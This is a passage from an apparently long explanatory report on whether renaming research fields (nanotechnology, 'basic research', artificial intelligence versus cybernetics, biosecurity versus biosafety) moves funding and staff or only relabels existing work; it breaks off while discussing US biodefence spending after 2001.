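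The executives' own reasons had a lot to do with money. Most thought the label helped them get funding and other resources. One used it because he wanted to work with the NNI. Another kept "nano" out of his company's name but was sure every venture capitalist would at least look at a business plan containing the word. Others feared that the field was overhyped and its reputation would collapse.

Outsiders were no better at telling the firms apart. Among executives at capable firms, 65 percent said that investors, consultants or journalists called their company a nanotechnology firm, compared with 62 percent at the other firms.

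A count of firms using the label would therefore have included some that did no nanoscale work and missed others that did. The study can't be used to estimate how large either error was across the economy, because the researchers chose only firms with a link to nanotechnology and found two-thirds of them through referrals. They also concede that the 100-nanometre limit is arbitrary.

In *Field Expansion and Contraction*, Grodal (2018) followed five communities involved in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. Futurists and government officials, whom she places at the core of the field, at first widened its membership and meaning to bring in money and prestige. The money then attracted service providers, entrepreneurs and scientists, some of whom stretched the meaning further. The core groups came to see this as a threat to their identity and access to resources, and they tried to narrow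 the field again.

Drexler blamed other specialists for the widening, but in Grodal's account the futurists helped start it. The order of events she describes also fits the idea that names follow money, at least for the newcomers, who claimed to belong after the resources had grown. But she traced who claimed membership, so her account doesn't show how much their work changed after they joined.

### What a new name was worth to investors

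Financial markets offer a cleaner test of a name's value, because a company announces its new name on a known day. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that switched to internet-related "dotcom" names. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares earned abnormal returns (the part of a gain or loss that general market movements do not explain) totalling about 74 percent. Companies with little internet business gained about as much as companies with a lot, and the study found no sign that prices fell back afterwards.

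The gain reflects what investors believed, and may also reflect other news that a company announced alongside its new name. Share prices rose more when a company combined the new name with other strategic investments than when the change was purely cosmetic, so investors did not ignore substance entirely. Rau describes the effect as a feature of "hot markets", in which people buy any firm with even a vague connection to a fashionable industry. Granqvist and colleagues note that a dotcom name became a liability after the internet crash.

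Cooper, Rau and Huseyin Gulen later found a similar pattern in mutual funds. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Mutual Fund Name Change May Equal Gain*, funds that took a name suggesting a popular investment style had inflows of 30 percent over the following year, 26 percent more than funds that moved to an unpopular style. The funds' performance did not explain the difference. In the year before the change, the funds lost about 5 percent of their money to withdrawals, so managers seem to have changed names when their funds were in trouble.

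Grant reviewers should be harder to impress than investors, since they read a full proposal and can ask what the applicant will do. A legislator looking at the total for a whole field has much less information and is more like the dotcom investor.

### Scientists who changed the description

Scientists also adjust their descriptions to suit their audience. In *The Idea of ‘Basic Research’ in Language and Practice* (2004), the social scientist Jane Calvert identified six definitions of "basic research" from interviews with 49 researchers and policy makers in Britain and the United States. Some people gave one definition and then used another later in the same interview.

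Science|Business' *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?* (2006) reports a second paper from these interviews, in which Calvert found that scientists could make their work appear more applied when funders wanted applications, or call it basic to protect it from demands for quick results. One scientist said they used the word early in conversations with companies to make clear that nothing patentable was likely to come out of the grant.

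Officials also reclassified nuclear fusion from "applied" to "basic" research because a working power station was a long way off. One policy maker explained that an applied programme is judged on how soon it becomes practical, so calling it basic could "defer the evaluation somewhat". In the national totals, basic research would rise and applied research would fall, although the reclassification had not changed any experiments.

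Calvert's interviews show how relabelling works and why people defend vague terms. When she suggested replacing the term "basic research", the policy makers were unenthusiastic. But 49 interviews can't establish how often scientists change their descriptions, or how much money they gain by it.

### Counting papers with different search terms

An analyst who uses papers instead of company names or interviews still has to decide which papers belong to the field. In *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies* (Wang, Porter and colleagues, 2019), the number of papers counted for 1991 to 2017 depends heavily on that decision.

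| Rule for including a paper | Papers found |
|---|---|
| It appeared in a source that the Web of Science database classes as nanoscience and nanotechnology | 478,680 |
| Its title, abstract or keywords contain a word beginning with "nano" | 1,505,890 |
| It meets any part of a nine-part search, including both rules above | 2,313,133 |

The widest search finds almost five times as many papers as the narrowest. Searching for "nano" alone brings in irrelevant papers, such as those on sodium nitrite, whose formula is NaNO2, and on the film *Nanook of the North*. It also misses papers on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, that don't use the prefix. After removing errors and duplicates, Wang and colleagues were left with about 2.2 million papers.

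The researchers had to make many judgements about what to count as nanotechnology. They considered adding 95,373 papers about plasmons, which are waves of electrons in a material. Many belonged more to optics or physics, so the researchers kept only the 61,773 that also mentioned a term such as "film" or "quantum". In a sample of 20, they rated the equivalent of 13.5 as nanotechnology. One member of the team, who had long experience of tracking the field but was not a nanotechnology researcher, did most of the rating. Another team could reasonably have included different papers, and the researchers say that no single formulation is right.

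Some conclusions hold despite these differences. For papers published in 2006, four of the more elaborate searches found between about 46,000 and 87,000 articles but ranked the ten most productive countries in the same order. A search of only ten core journals found 9,027 articles and favoured American institutions. So a ranking of countries may be fairly reliable even when the total is not, provided that the search covers enough journals.

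Papers and funding can also move in opposite directions. American nanotechnology papers rose by 59 percent between 2007 and 2017, while US nanotechnology funding declined, according to Wang and colleagues. Researchers may have continued the same work on other grants, or published the results of earlier ones. Some of the increase may also have come from the database covering more publications over time. Both the funding cuts and the growth in papers are therefore poor evidence of whether the work stopped or suffered.

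The field's content also shifted. Between 2007 and 2017, the share of nanotechnology papers in physics journals fell from 39 to 28 percent, and the share in chemistry journals rose from 36 to 44 percent. (A journal can count under both.) The number of physics papers still increased, so chemists were not simply displacing physicists. A count of papers can't show whether chemists were doing new work or using the name more often for work they already did.

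### Words that put a grant at risk

In 2025 many American researchers had reason to remove certain words from their grants. In January, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and for what he called "gender ideology". Within weeks, staff at the National Science Foundation (NSF) were checking active grants against a list of words that included "women", "trauma" and "barriers".

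In February, Senator Ted Cruz published his own list of more than 3,400 NSF grants, worth over $2 billion, that his committee's staff said promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas. The staff had used keywords to pick them out. ProPublica found that the list included a project on the evolution of mint plants, apparently because it matched "diversify", which referred to the plants, and "female", which referred to a young scientist the grant would support. A list like this overstates the amount of research on a subject, as a search for "nano" does.

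A flag did not in itself end a grant. Terminations are better documented than flags because agencies sent formal notices. NIH began cancelling grants on subjects such as transgender health in February and March 2025. NSF followed in April and ended more than 1,500 grants, telling researchers that their projects no longer matched its priorities. Termination totals do not measure the effect of the word lists, because staff made some decisions by reading the project, and the government cut off other grants over disputes with particular universities, such as Columbia and Harvard.

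Evidence that applicants removed words is weaker. Researchers told journalists in 2025 that they were removing terms that might attract attention, sometimes on the advice of officials. In March, two scientists told KFF Health News that NIH staff had urged them to remove references to mRNA vaccines from their applications. Such accounts show that some people changed their wording, but not how many did, or whether they also changed the research, since a scientist who deletes "women" from an abstract could still recruit the same number of women to the study.

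The use of a flagged word could fall among new grants because agencies are rejecting proposals that contain it, because researchers have stopped proposing such studies, or because they are proposing them in other language. The first two reduce the research and the third mostly hides it, so the fall alone cannot establish how much work has merely been relabelled.

The court rulings concern the terminations and the policies behind them:

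- In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled that NIH's terminations were unlawful because the agency had not given reasoned explanations for them.
- The same month a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by ending University of California researchers' grants because of their connection with DEI. This was a preliminary ruling.
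- In August 2025 the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, let NIH go ahead with the terminations during the appeal. The majority thought that claims over grant money probably belonged in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims. A different majority of five left in force Young's ruling against the guidance that NIH had used.
- In December 2025 NIH settled another part of the Boston case by agreeing to review applications that it had delayed or refused under the disputed policies.

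These rulings make the budget figures harder to interpret. A database may still list a grant as terminated after a court has restored it, or as active after the laboratory has dismissed its staff. An analyst needs the payment dates as well as the grant's official status.

### How to check whether the work changed

A change in a labelled budget is good evidence that officials are counting or spending differently. It is weak evidence about research until someone has separated new work from old. In an invented example, a field's labelled budget rises from $100 million to $300 million. The extra $200 million might consist of:

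| Source of the increase | Amount | New money? | New work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing grants that the agency now counts under the name | $80 million | No | No |
| Larger grants for the same research | $70 million | Yes | No |
| Grants for new topics or methods | $50 million | Yes | Yes |

Here the money counted under the label has grown by $200 million, funding by $120 million and spending on new lines of work by $50 million. The middle row is easy to overlook, but a laboratory that does more of the same research with a larger grant has still gained from the name.

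To fill in such a table, an analyst should start with a list of research groups drawn up before the name began to attract money, such as every group that an NSF division funded in 1998. A list of groups that later used the label would leave out those that did the same work without it. The analyst would then collect each group's grants and papers from several years before and after the programme began. The label and closely related terms would have to be deleted from the text, because otherwise the comparison would only show that people had started writing "nano".

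The next step is to compare the instruments the groups used, the materials or organisms they studied, the quantities they measured and the earlier papers they cited. Their departments are less informative, because a team from one discipline can still draw on many others. In 2002 and 2003, 63.5 percent of the papers in eight nanotechnology journals each had authors from only one discipline, which makes the field look like several old ones under a common prefix. Yet in five projects on molecular motors, teams with fairly narrow backgrounds used references and instruments from many disciplines.

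Research changes over time whatever it is called, so the analyst also needs to look at similar groups that did not adopt the name. Suppose that five years later, the groups that adopted it still used 70 percent of their earlier methods, and the comparison groups still used 75 percent. The name would then be associated with only 5 percentage points of extra change. Even that difference might reflect which groups chose the name, since a laboratory already planning to change direction has more reason to adopt a new one. People who do not know which groups adopted the name should read a sample of the papers, because software can misclassify new vocabulary as a new method.

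The analyst should count new groups separately, because a name can change a field by bringing in people who would otherwise have worked on something else, even if the established laboratories carry on as before. For these newcomers, the analyst would look at what they did in their previous posts.

The same procedure works when using a word puts funding at risk. The analyst would follow the groups that used the word before 2025 and compare their old and new protocols with the flagged words removed. If the participants, measurements and hypotheses stay the same, the researchers have changed only the description. If a study on differences between women and men no longer reports results by sex, the research itself has changed. Groups that stop applying for funding have no new protocol to compare, so the analyst would have to interview them or find their unsubmitted drafts.

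## Did the name "artificial intelligence" take money and people away from cybernetics?

The name "artificial intelligence" probably took very little money from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, chose the name in 1955 partly to keep his work separate from cybernetics, and it gave a small group of researchers their own identity. But American AI laboratories grew in the 1960s on new military money, and a leading cybernetics laboratory declined after 1970 because its military sponsors stopped paying for that kind of research. The name "cybernetics" had a larger effect in the Soviet Union, where it helped whole disciplines return to favour after Stalin's death.

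### What cybernetics covered

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the field in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action and corrects the next one. A thermostat uses feedback to keep a room at a steady temperature, and the body does something similar by sweating and shivering. Wiener thought the same mathematics could describe both.

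The historian Slava Gerovitch explains in Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) that cyberneticians took ideas from physiology, psychology, thermodynamics and engineering, and applied each to organisms, machines and societies. They described the brain as a logical network and human conversation as the sending of coded messages. Gerovitch finds the result "rather chaotic and eclectic", but thinks shared mathematics unified it. For example, one theory covered both feedback in control engineering and the removal of noise from a signal.

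This breadth attracted members because they could join without giving up their own subjects. The Macy Foundation in New York had been holding meetings on feedback since 1946, two years before the field had a name. The organisers added "Cybernetics" to the meetings' title after Wiener's book came out. Müller (2000), in *A Brief History of the BCL*, lists psychiatrists, electrical engineers, zoologists, ethnologists and philosophers among the participants in 1949, and economists by 1953. The anthropologist Margaret Mead and the mathematician John von Neumann also attended.

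The members sometimes disagreed about what they were looking at. At one meeting the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby presented his work on homeostasis, the way a system keeps itself in balance. The engineer Julian Bigelow replied that Ashby's version might be "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". Ashby had built a machine called the homeostat to demonstrate the idea. *The computer got it wrong* (Searson, 2022), a thesis on the history of AI, reports that Ronald Kline's book *The Cybernetics Moment* describes how different disciplines interpreted this machine differently. Kline sees cybernetics as a set of loosely related ideas from many fields, which made it easy to join but hard to defend as a single discipline.

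### Why McCarthy wanted another name

McCarthy's dissatisfaction began with a book on the theory of intelligent machines, for which he and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, invited papers in the early 1950s. Shannon wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence, so they called it *Automata Studies*. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled finding many of the papers "pedestrian". When he planned a summer meeting on the subject in 1955, he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast" with a name that stated the goal.

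McCarthy explained his other reasons in a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that one purpose of the new term was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'", whose "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided". An analogue machine represents a quantity by something that varies continuously, such as a voltage. McCarthy came to believe that researchers should instead program digital computers, which can manipulate symbols in separate steps.

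McCarthy's remaining reason was that he did not want to accept Wiener "as a guru" or have to argue with him. Wiener could be a difficult colleague. In a blog post on the origin of the name, Mishra quotes an otherwise admiring obituary that describes Wiener snoring through lectures and then asking awkward questions. Wiener had also quarrelled with Shannon, one of McCarthy's co-organisers, over who deserved credit for information theory.

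McCarthy was openly doing boundary-work, but he described his motives about thirty years later. He warned that he had not checked any documents and that the subject needed a historian. He misremembered at least one detail, the amount he had requested from the Rockefeller Foundation. He recalled $15,000, but the Rockefeller Archive Center gives the figure as $13,500, for a two-month meeting.

The new name did not win over the Foundation. Robert Morison, its director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. He told McCarthy that this "new field of mathematical models for thought" was still hard to grasp, and called the grant "a modest gamble". In the 1940s, the Foundation had also funded Wiener's research with Arturo Rosenblueth on feedback in the human body. AI's first grant therefore came from a patron of cybernetics, and it was too small to have taken much money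 from anyone else.

The summer 1956 meeting did not change what many people worked on either. About 20 scientists took part, some for only a few days or hours, according to Hertog (2026). Warren McCulloch, who had chaired the Macy conferences, stopped by to discuss his view of the brain as a computing machine. McCarthy recalled no real joint work. Those already studying machine intelligence mostly continued as before, and those who mainly worked on other problems did not switch to AI.

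### Who paid for the AI laboratories

The best evidence that the name helped comes from 1958, when McCarthy and his colleague Marvin Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of MIT that they wanted to start an AI laboratory. McCarthy recalled that Wiesner welcomed the idea instead of responding "with a blank stare", and McCarthy gave the Dartmouth meeting some of the credit. Wiesner regarded Wiener as his mentor, so he had no obvious reason to see the laboratory as a choice against cybernetics.

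Other organisations disliked the name or the subject. IBM had tolerated AI research in the 1950s, including Arthur Samuel's checkers program, but McCarthy remembered the company as "intolerant of AI" from 1959 until about 1983. He thought this probably harmed the career of Nathaniel Rochester, an IBM researcher who had signed the Dartmouth proposal.

The large sums came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon agency later renamed DARPA. Around 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued that the military was building huge command and control systems without supporting the science behind them. ARPA offered to create an office and a budget for that science if Licklider would run it. From 1963 his office funded Project MAC, a large MIT computing project, along with other AI work. Minsky remembered that there was "no way to spend that much money", so he never had to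 choose between projects. McCarthy moved to Stanford, where the Defense Department became the main funder of his AI laboratory.

McCarthy attributed this good fortune to Licklider and to ARPA's "new money", which became available when he and his colleagues were ready to ask for it. Licklider's office barely consulted the scientific establishment. McCarthy thought that AI would have grown much more slowly if its supporters had had to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and psychologists at the NSF.

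Licklider was not hostile to cybernetics, and had attended Wiener's weekly discussion circle and sat in on his lectures. But he saw command and control as a problem of people working with computers, and he wanted machines that would respond to a user at once. Researchers who wrote programs and built shared computer systems could provide such machines more readily than researchers who built artificial neurons.

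### The end of the Biological Computer Laboratory

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna who had edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences, opened the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in January 1958. Its members studied how living things perceive and compute, and tried to build machines on the same principles. One machine, the Numarete, could recognise how many objects were in front of it. It used a network of light-sensitive cells that all worked at the same time, whereas an ordinary computer of the period followed a program one step at a time. Ashby took up a permanent post at the laboratory in 1961.

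Almost all of the laboratory's money came from outside the university. Müller lists its 25 grants between 1958 and 1974:

| Sponsor | Number of grants |
|---|---|
| US Air Force | 15 |
| US Navy and US Army | 2 |
| US Public Health Service | 2 |
| National Science Foundation | 2 |
| NASA and the US Office of Education | 2 |
| Private foundations | 2 |

Only three of the 25 grants had "cybernetics" in the title. Von Foerster's group more often wrote of "Systems with Mind-Like Behavior" or "Intelligent, Complex Systems". The laboratory also promoted the word "bionics" for analyzing biological processes and imitating them on computers. Müller describes bionics as an alternative to "artificial intelligence" that was less successful in the long run.

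The Biological Computer Laboratory's dependence on military funding became a serious problem after Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969. The amendment, whose supporters were reacting to the Vietnam War, limited military research money to projects with a direct military application. This hurt basic research most, and none of the laboratory's projects qualified for the money.

In a later article, *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, Müller gave more weight to a change inside the Air Force. At about the same time, the Air Force closed the information sciences office that had paid for much of the laboratory's work, and the two civilian officials who had supported it, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, lost their positions. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a University of Georgia researcher who depended on the same office, had been promised a larger contract, but in January 1970 he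 learned by telegram that there had been no money since December. The new law may have prompted the closure, but Müller's account does not establish that it did.

The money ran out gradually. The Air Force gave von Foerster another grant, which ran from October 1970 to September 1972. In July 1970 he was travelling to Washington almost every second week to look for sponsors. By August 1972 the laboratory had one employee left, and he was paying her himself.

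He asked the NSF for $917,841 over four years for a project called "Cognitive Technology", and the Air Force for $99,906 to develop new methods of information processing. Neither title mentioned cybernetics, and both applications failed, so dropping the word evidently did not help him with government agencies. In his last successful proposal, he asked POINT, a small foundation in San Francisco, for $16,000 for a project called "Cybernetics of Cybernetics".

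Müller also quotes anonymous reviewers of von Foerster's late proposals, which included terminals where citizens could query a shared database in ordinary language. A specialist in perception thought the proposed machines could not deal with the known range of human mental states. A computer expert wanted a different programming language, and a reviewer who was probably a social scientist doubted the work would be useful to society. Another reviewer found the idea "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction".

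Müller suspects that this last reviewer had links to MIT, because the comments showed familiarity with the projects of Terry Winograd and Seymour Papert, who worked on AI there. If so, the review is the most direct evidence that someone close to AI helped keep money from cybernetics. But the other reviewers also objected, and computers that could answer a citizen's questions on any subject were far beyond what anyone could build in 1972.

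Von Foerster decided to retire in 1974, and the laboratory closed because it had neither money nor a successor. It had also done almost no teaching in its first decade, so there was no degree programme to sustain its posts. AI was more secure because its researchers had become part of computer science. A history column in Communications of the ACM describes AI as a key component in the emergence of that discipline. University departments could then give AI researchers students and permanent jobs, even when a sponsor withdrew.

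### The name, the methods and the patrons

In Searson's summary, Kline dates AI's separation from cybernetics to the Dartmouth meeting and attributes it mainly to a disagreement over methods. AI researchers wanted to manipulate symbols and took ideas from psychology, while cyberneticians worked with continuous signals and took ideas from the physiology of the brain. The historian Paul Edwards similarly describes AI researchers as trying to create a mind in software and cyberneticians as trying to create a brain in hardware.

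This difference was older than the name. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who became leading figures in AI, started working on intelligent programs in 1954. By the summer of 1956 their team had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Samuel had one that learned to play checkers. According to McCarthy, programming was first publicly emphasized as the key to machine intelligence at the Dartmouth meeting, but Alan Turing had already made the point in 1950.

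For some years after 1956, Newell and Simon used AI's methods but continued to call their work "complex information processing", and they remained among the most successful researchers in the field. McCarthy claimed that the organisations that resisted the name "artificial intelligence" longest contributed little to the subject. Even if he was right, Newell and Simon's early success shows that a group could do well without the label.

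Von Foerster's laboratory, by contrast, used words such as "intelligent" and "cognitive" in its grant titles, but its methods were different and it lost its funding anyway. Two examples can't prove a general rule, but they suggest that the label mattered less than what a group could offer its sponsors.

The sponsors' needs explain more of the outcome. The military paid for both kinds of research in the 1960s, when it had plenty of money for basic science. The Mansfield Amendment also applied to ARPA, but AI researchers could argue that their programs were relevant to command and control, and Licklider's successors there agreed. Nobody at the Biological Computer Laboratory had an equally good argument. The influence of methods is hard to separate from that of sponsors, since ARPA's interest in interactive computing favoured people who wrote programs.

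The name may still have influenced careers. A student who wanted to build intelligent machines could tell immediately what an "artificial intelligence" laboratory was for, while "cybernetics" might have meant anything from radar to family therapy. That advantage would have grown as more laboratories and courses adopted the name. But no one appears to have counted how many people the name drew away from cybernetics.

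McCarthy complained that historians of AI were neglecting old grant proposals and the memoranda in which agencies explained their decisions. As with nanotechnology, the files on rejected proposals would be the best evidence of whether the name mattered.

### A shelter for banned sciences in the Soviet Union

Soviet journalists began attacking cybernetics in 1950. According to Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), the first critic seems to have known the subject only from an issue of *Time* with a computer on its cover. Another critic called cybernetics a "modish pseudo-theory", and libraries withdrew Wiener's book.

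At the same time, the Soviet government was spending heavily on computers to design nuclear weapons. The engineers who built them avoided words that might arouse suspicion. They wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information", and they called information theory "the statistical theory of electrical signal transmission with noise". The campaign against cybernetics changed the language of military computing but did not stop its funding.

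Stalin died in 1953, and Soviet scientists gained influence from their work on the hydrogen bomb. In August 1955, the same month as McCarthy and his colleagues' Dartmouth proposal, three prominent figures in military computing defended cybernetics in a leading philosophy journal. They argued that it worked and must therefore be compatible with official ideology. By 1961 the Communist Party's programme included cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism.

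Researchers in fields that Stalin's officials had suppressed or distrusted then found the approved name useful. They joined the programme of the Academy of Sciences' Council on Cybernetics, which Gerovitch calls an institutional "umbrella" in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*.

| Field | Its name within cybernetics | What it challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Biological cybernetics | The followers of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics |
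| Non-Pavlovian physiology | Physiological cybernetics | Ivan Pavlov's theory of conditioned reflexes |
| Structural linguistics | Cybernetic linguistics | The traditional historical study of languages |
| Mathematical economics | Economic cybernetics | Ideological objections to mathematical methods |

The new name helped the geneticists do work that had been politically dangerous, not just attract more money. Genetics and mathematical economics had already begun to return to universities after Stalin's death, so the name was not the only cause of their recovery. But the Council gave researchers official protection and a reason to ask for posts.

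The number of such posts was growing. The CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) reported four new journals and new institutes in six cities, which roughly doubled the number of institutes. The institute in Baku was to have 14 laboratories, and a planned cybernetics centre in Kiev was to house 6,000 people. Some of this growth was relabelling too, since officials had created the institutes in Baku and Yerevan by reorganising existing computer centres.

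Official approval did not guarantee equipment. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in Moscow in 1963 to plan a computer network for the whole economy, did not receive its first computer until 1967. It had no building of its own, so it installed the machine in a local high school. When Soviet economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share its network, an official replied, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." Government departments also resisted a system that threatened their control over economic decisions, and the institute eventually dropped the network from its plans.

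### How the CIA misread the Soviet label

American intelligence analysts saw the breadth of Soviet cybernetics as evidence that the Soviets were ahead of the United States. The Soviet subject index for cybernetics had more than 80 main headings, including computers, probability theory, game theory, mathematical genetics and automatic control. American researchers worked on these subjects too, but under separate names and in separate departments. Comparing what the two countries called cybernetics was therefore bound to show a large gap.

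In October 1962, John Ford, who led a CIA task force on cybernetics, told the White House that the communist countries had a joint programme for cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for developing it. President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger warned the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, that if America continued to neglect cybernetics, "we are finished".

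The president then asked Wiesner, by now his science adviser, to set up a panel of experts. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, concluded that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research (the mathematical study of how to run an organisation) that American companies were already doing.

Simon, who was also involved in the panel's work, later joked that its members had been too honest. If they had confirmed the threat instead of calling the CIA's report a fairy story, he wrote, American AI would have had "all the funding it could possibly use for years to come". Licklider's office began funding AI on a large scale at about the same time, but it had its own reasons, and the timing alone does not show that fear of Soviet cybernetics led to the funding.

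The CIA continued to issue warnings. In a 1966 report, its analysts counted more than 100 new Soviet computer centres and suggested that some might join a national network. In 1968, though, all of Lithuania had only nine computers. The analysts also described the Soviets as "late-comers" to heuristic programming, in which a computer searches for a solution with rules of thumb, and found that Soviet methods were based on American work. Heuristic programming was central to what Americans called artificial intelligence, and the United States' lead in that field was a clue that the broad category of cybernetics was misleading.

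Gerovitch argues that the scare also harmed cybernetics in America. The field was already under some suspicion because Wiener had refused to do military research after Hiroshima and the FBI was watching him, and its popularity in Moscow added to that suspicion. Von Foerster remembered that officials "wanted to chase out cybernetics as fast as they could", though he added that they had neglected it rather than suppressed it. The Air Force paid his laboratory for a project called "Cybernetics Research" from 1966 to 1969, after several years of warnings from the CIA, which is evidence against a general ban on the word.

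### When "artificial intelligence" became the name to avoid

AI researchers later had reason to avoid their own label. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, Britain's main public funder of university science, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics, to review the field. According to McCarthy's review of Lighthill's report, the Council wanted help deciding which funding requests to support.

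Lighthill's 1973 report questioned whether AI was a single field. He saw value in using computers to automate practical tasks and to study the brain. He mainly criticized the work meant to connect the two, especially the building of robots. If he was right, a funder could support automation as engineering and brain research as biology, and would have little reason to keep a separate budget for AI.

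McCarthy debated Lighthill on BBC television and asked why AI researchers should give up after 20 years when physicists had failed to master turbulence in 100. In a part the BBC did not broadcast, Lighthill replied that the physicists should give up on turbulence too. McCarthy blamed Lighthill's report for one of the "dry periods" in British AI funding.

When large sums returned in the 1980s, much of Britain's AI research went by another name. In 1983 the government launched the Alvey programme, which put about £350 million from the state and industry into information technology research over five years. One of its main parts covered "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs that solve problems using stored facts and rules, often collected from human experts. This part supported work that researchers elsewhere called AI, including expert systems and programming based on formal logic.

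The new name probably made the work easier to defend, since people associated Lighthill's criticisms with the old one, but it did not create the budget. British ministers had a reason to spend before anyone settled on a name for the research, because they feared that their own industry would fall behind Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers for AI.

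## What did separating biosecurity from biosafety do to budgets and staff?

After 2001 the United States spent billions of dollars on biosecurity, the prevention of theft or deliberate misuse of biological agents. Much of this paid for biodefence, which includes developing vaccines, drugs and tests to respond to a biological attack. Biosafety, the prevention of accidental exposure or release, gained no comparable research budget. Most of the biodefence money was new, but officials took some from AIDS research and other work in 2003, and in 2005 hundreds of microbiologists protested that biodefence was taking money from other research. There is no sign that any of it came from biosafety research. Some biosafety specialists think their field remains underfunded because universities and funders see it as a matter of following rules.

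### Asilomar left weapons off the agenda

In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and cause cancer. Many of the researchers had little training in handling dangerous microbes. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes laboratories where people handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection.

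The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* treated the danger as a problem of containment. It set out four levels of risk and matched each to precautions, from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the lowest level to air locks and showers at the highest. It also recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory and putting off a few experiments.

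The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference deliberately excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans, according to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*. Many people thought the Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, had largely dealt with weapons, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The organisers were not entirely sure, and three months after the meeting they asked the US arms control agency whether the treaty covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union had recently started a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its Asilomar delegation were involved in it, as the historian Matthew Cobb notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025).

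The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists to agree. A participant recalls in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that many of the meeting's leaders returned to Asilomar 25 years later and concluded that the original meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had kept to questions of safety. NIH had made its guidelines a condition of grants, so researchers who worked with recombinant DNA encountered the precautions as rules attached to funding for other research.

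### One word for pests, accidents and attacks

Farmers and veterinary officials were using "biosecurity" long before it became a national security term. According to Rappert's *The Definitions, Uses, and Implications of Biosecurity* (2009), it had probably most often meant keeping livestock and crops free from disease. After the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, officials and scientific academies increasingly used it to mean protection against deliberate attack. In 2006 the World Health Organization gave laboratories separate definitions of biosafety, which covered unintentional exposure and accidental release, and biosecurity, which covered unauthorised access, theft, misuse and intentional release.

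People have not kept to this distinction even in English. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus very probably escaped from the Pirbright research site in England. The official inquiry was into "breaches of biosecurity", though nobody suggested a deliberate release. At a workshop in Uganda the next year, many participants knew "biosecurity" as a word for controls on genetically modified crops, although the international treaty on genetically modified organisms is called the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety.

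French uses *biosécurité* for both biosecurity and biosafety, and Spanish uses *bioseguridad* for both, as Rappert points out. The Chinese term *shengwu anquan* is equally broad. China's law of that name, usually translated as the Biosecurity Law, covers laboratory accidents, epidemics and invasive species as well as biological weapons. An official who reads that a grant is for *biosécurité* can't tell from the word whether to spend it on locks and employee background checks or on protective clothing and training in its use. Anyone comparing what countries spend on "biosecurity" could also mistake a broader label for a bigger effort, as the CIA did with Soviet cybernetics.

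Some measures serve both biosafety and biosecurity. At the Ugandan workshop, Ben Steyn, an adviser to South Africa's military surgeon general, argued that natural diseases were a far greater danger to Africa than biological weapons. He thought that training scientists to work safely would also help prevent the theft of pathogens, at a cost African laboratories could afford. But the United States was by far the largest national funder of laboratory security abroad, through programmes in its defence and state departments. Laboratories that wanted better equipment therefore had a reason to describe their needs as security needs.

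A few weeks later, at an international forum on biosecurity in Budapest, someone proposed a high-level group to clarify what the word meant. The experts in that session rejected the idea and preferred to stop using the word. They agreed to talk about minimising the natural, accidental and deliberate spread of disease instead. The forum's final report still used "biosecurity" frequently. Rappert suspects the umbrella term has been useful because it is so flexible.

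### The open letter of 2005

Ari Schuler, an analyst at the University of Pittsburgh, estimated that US civilian biodefence spending rose from $414 million in fiscal 2001 to about $7.6 billion in fiscal 2005. Most of the National Institutes of Health's share went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). NIAID drew up research plans for three categories of microbe, beginning with those that cause smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague. It also paid for a network of high-security laboratories and regional research centres.

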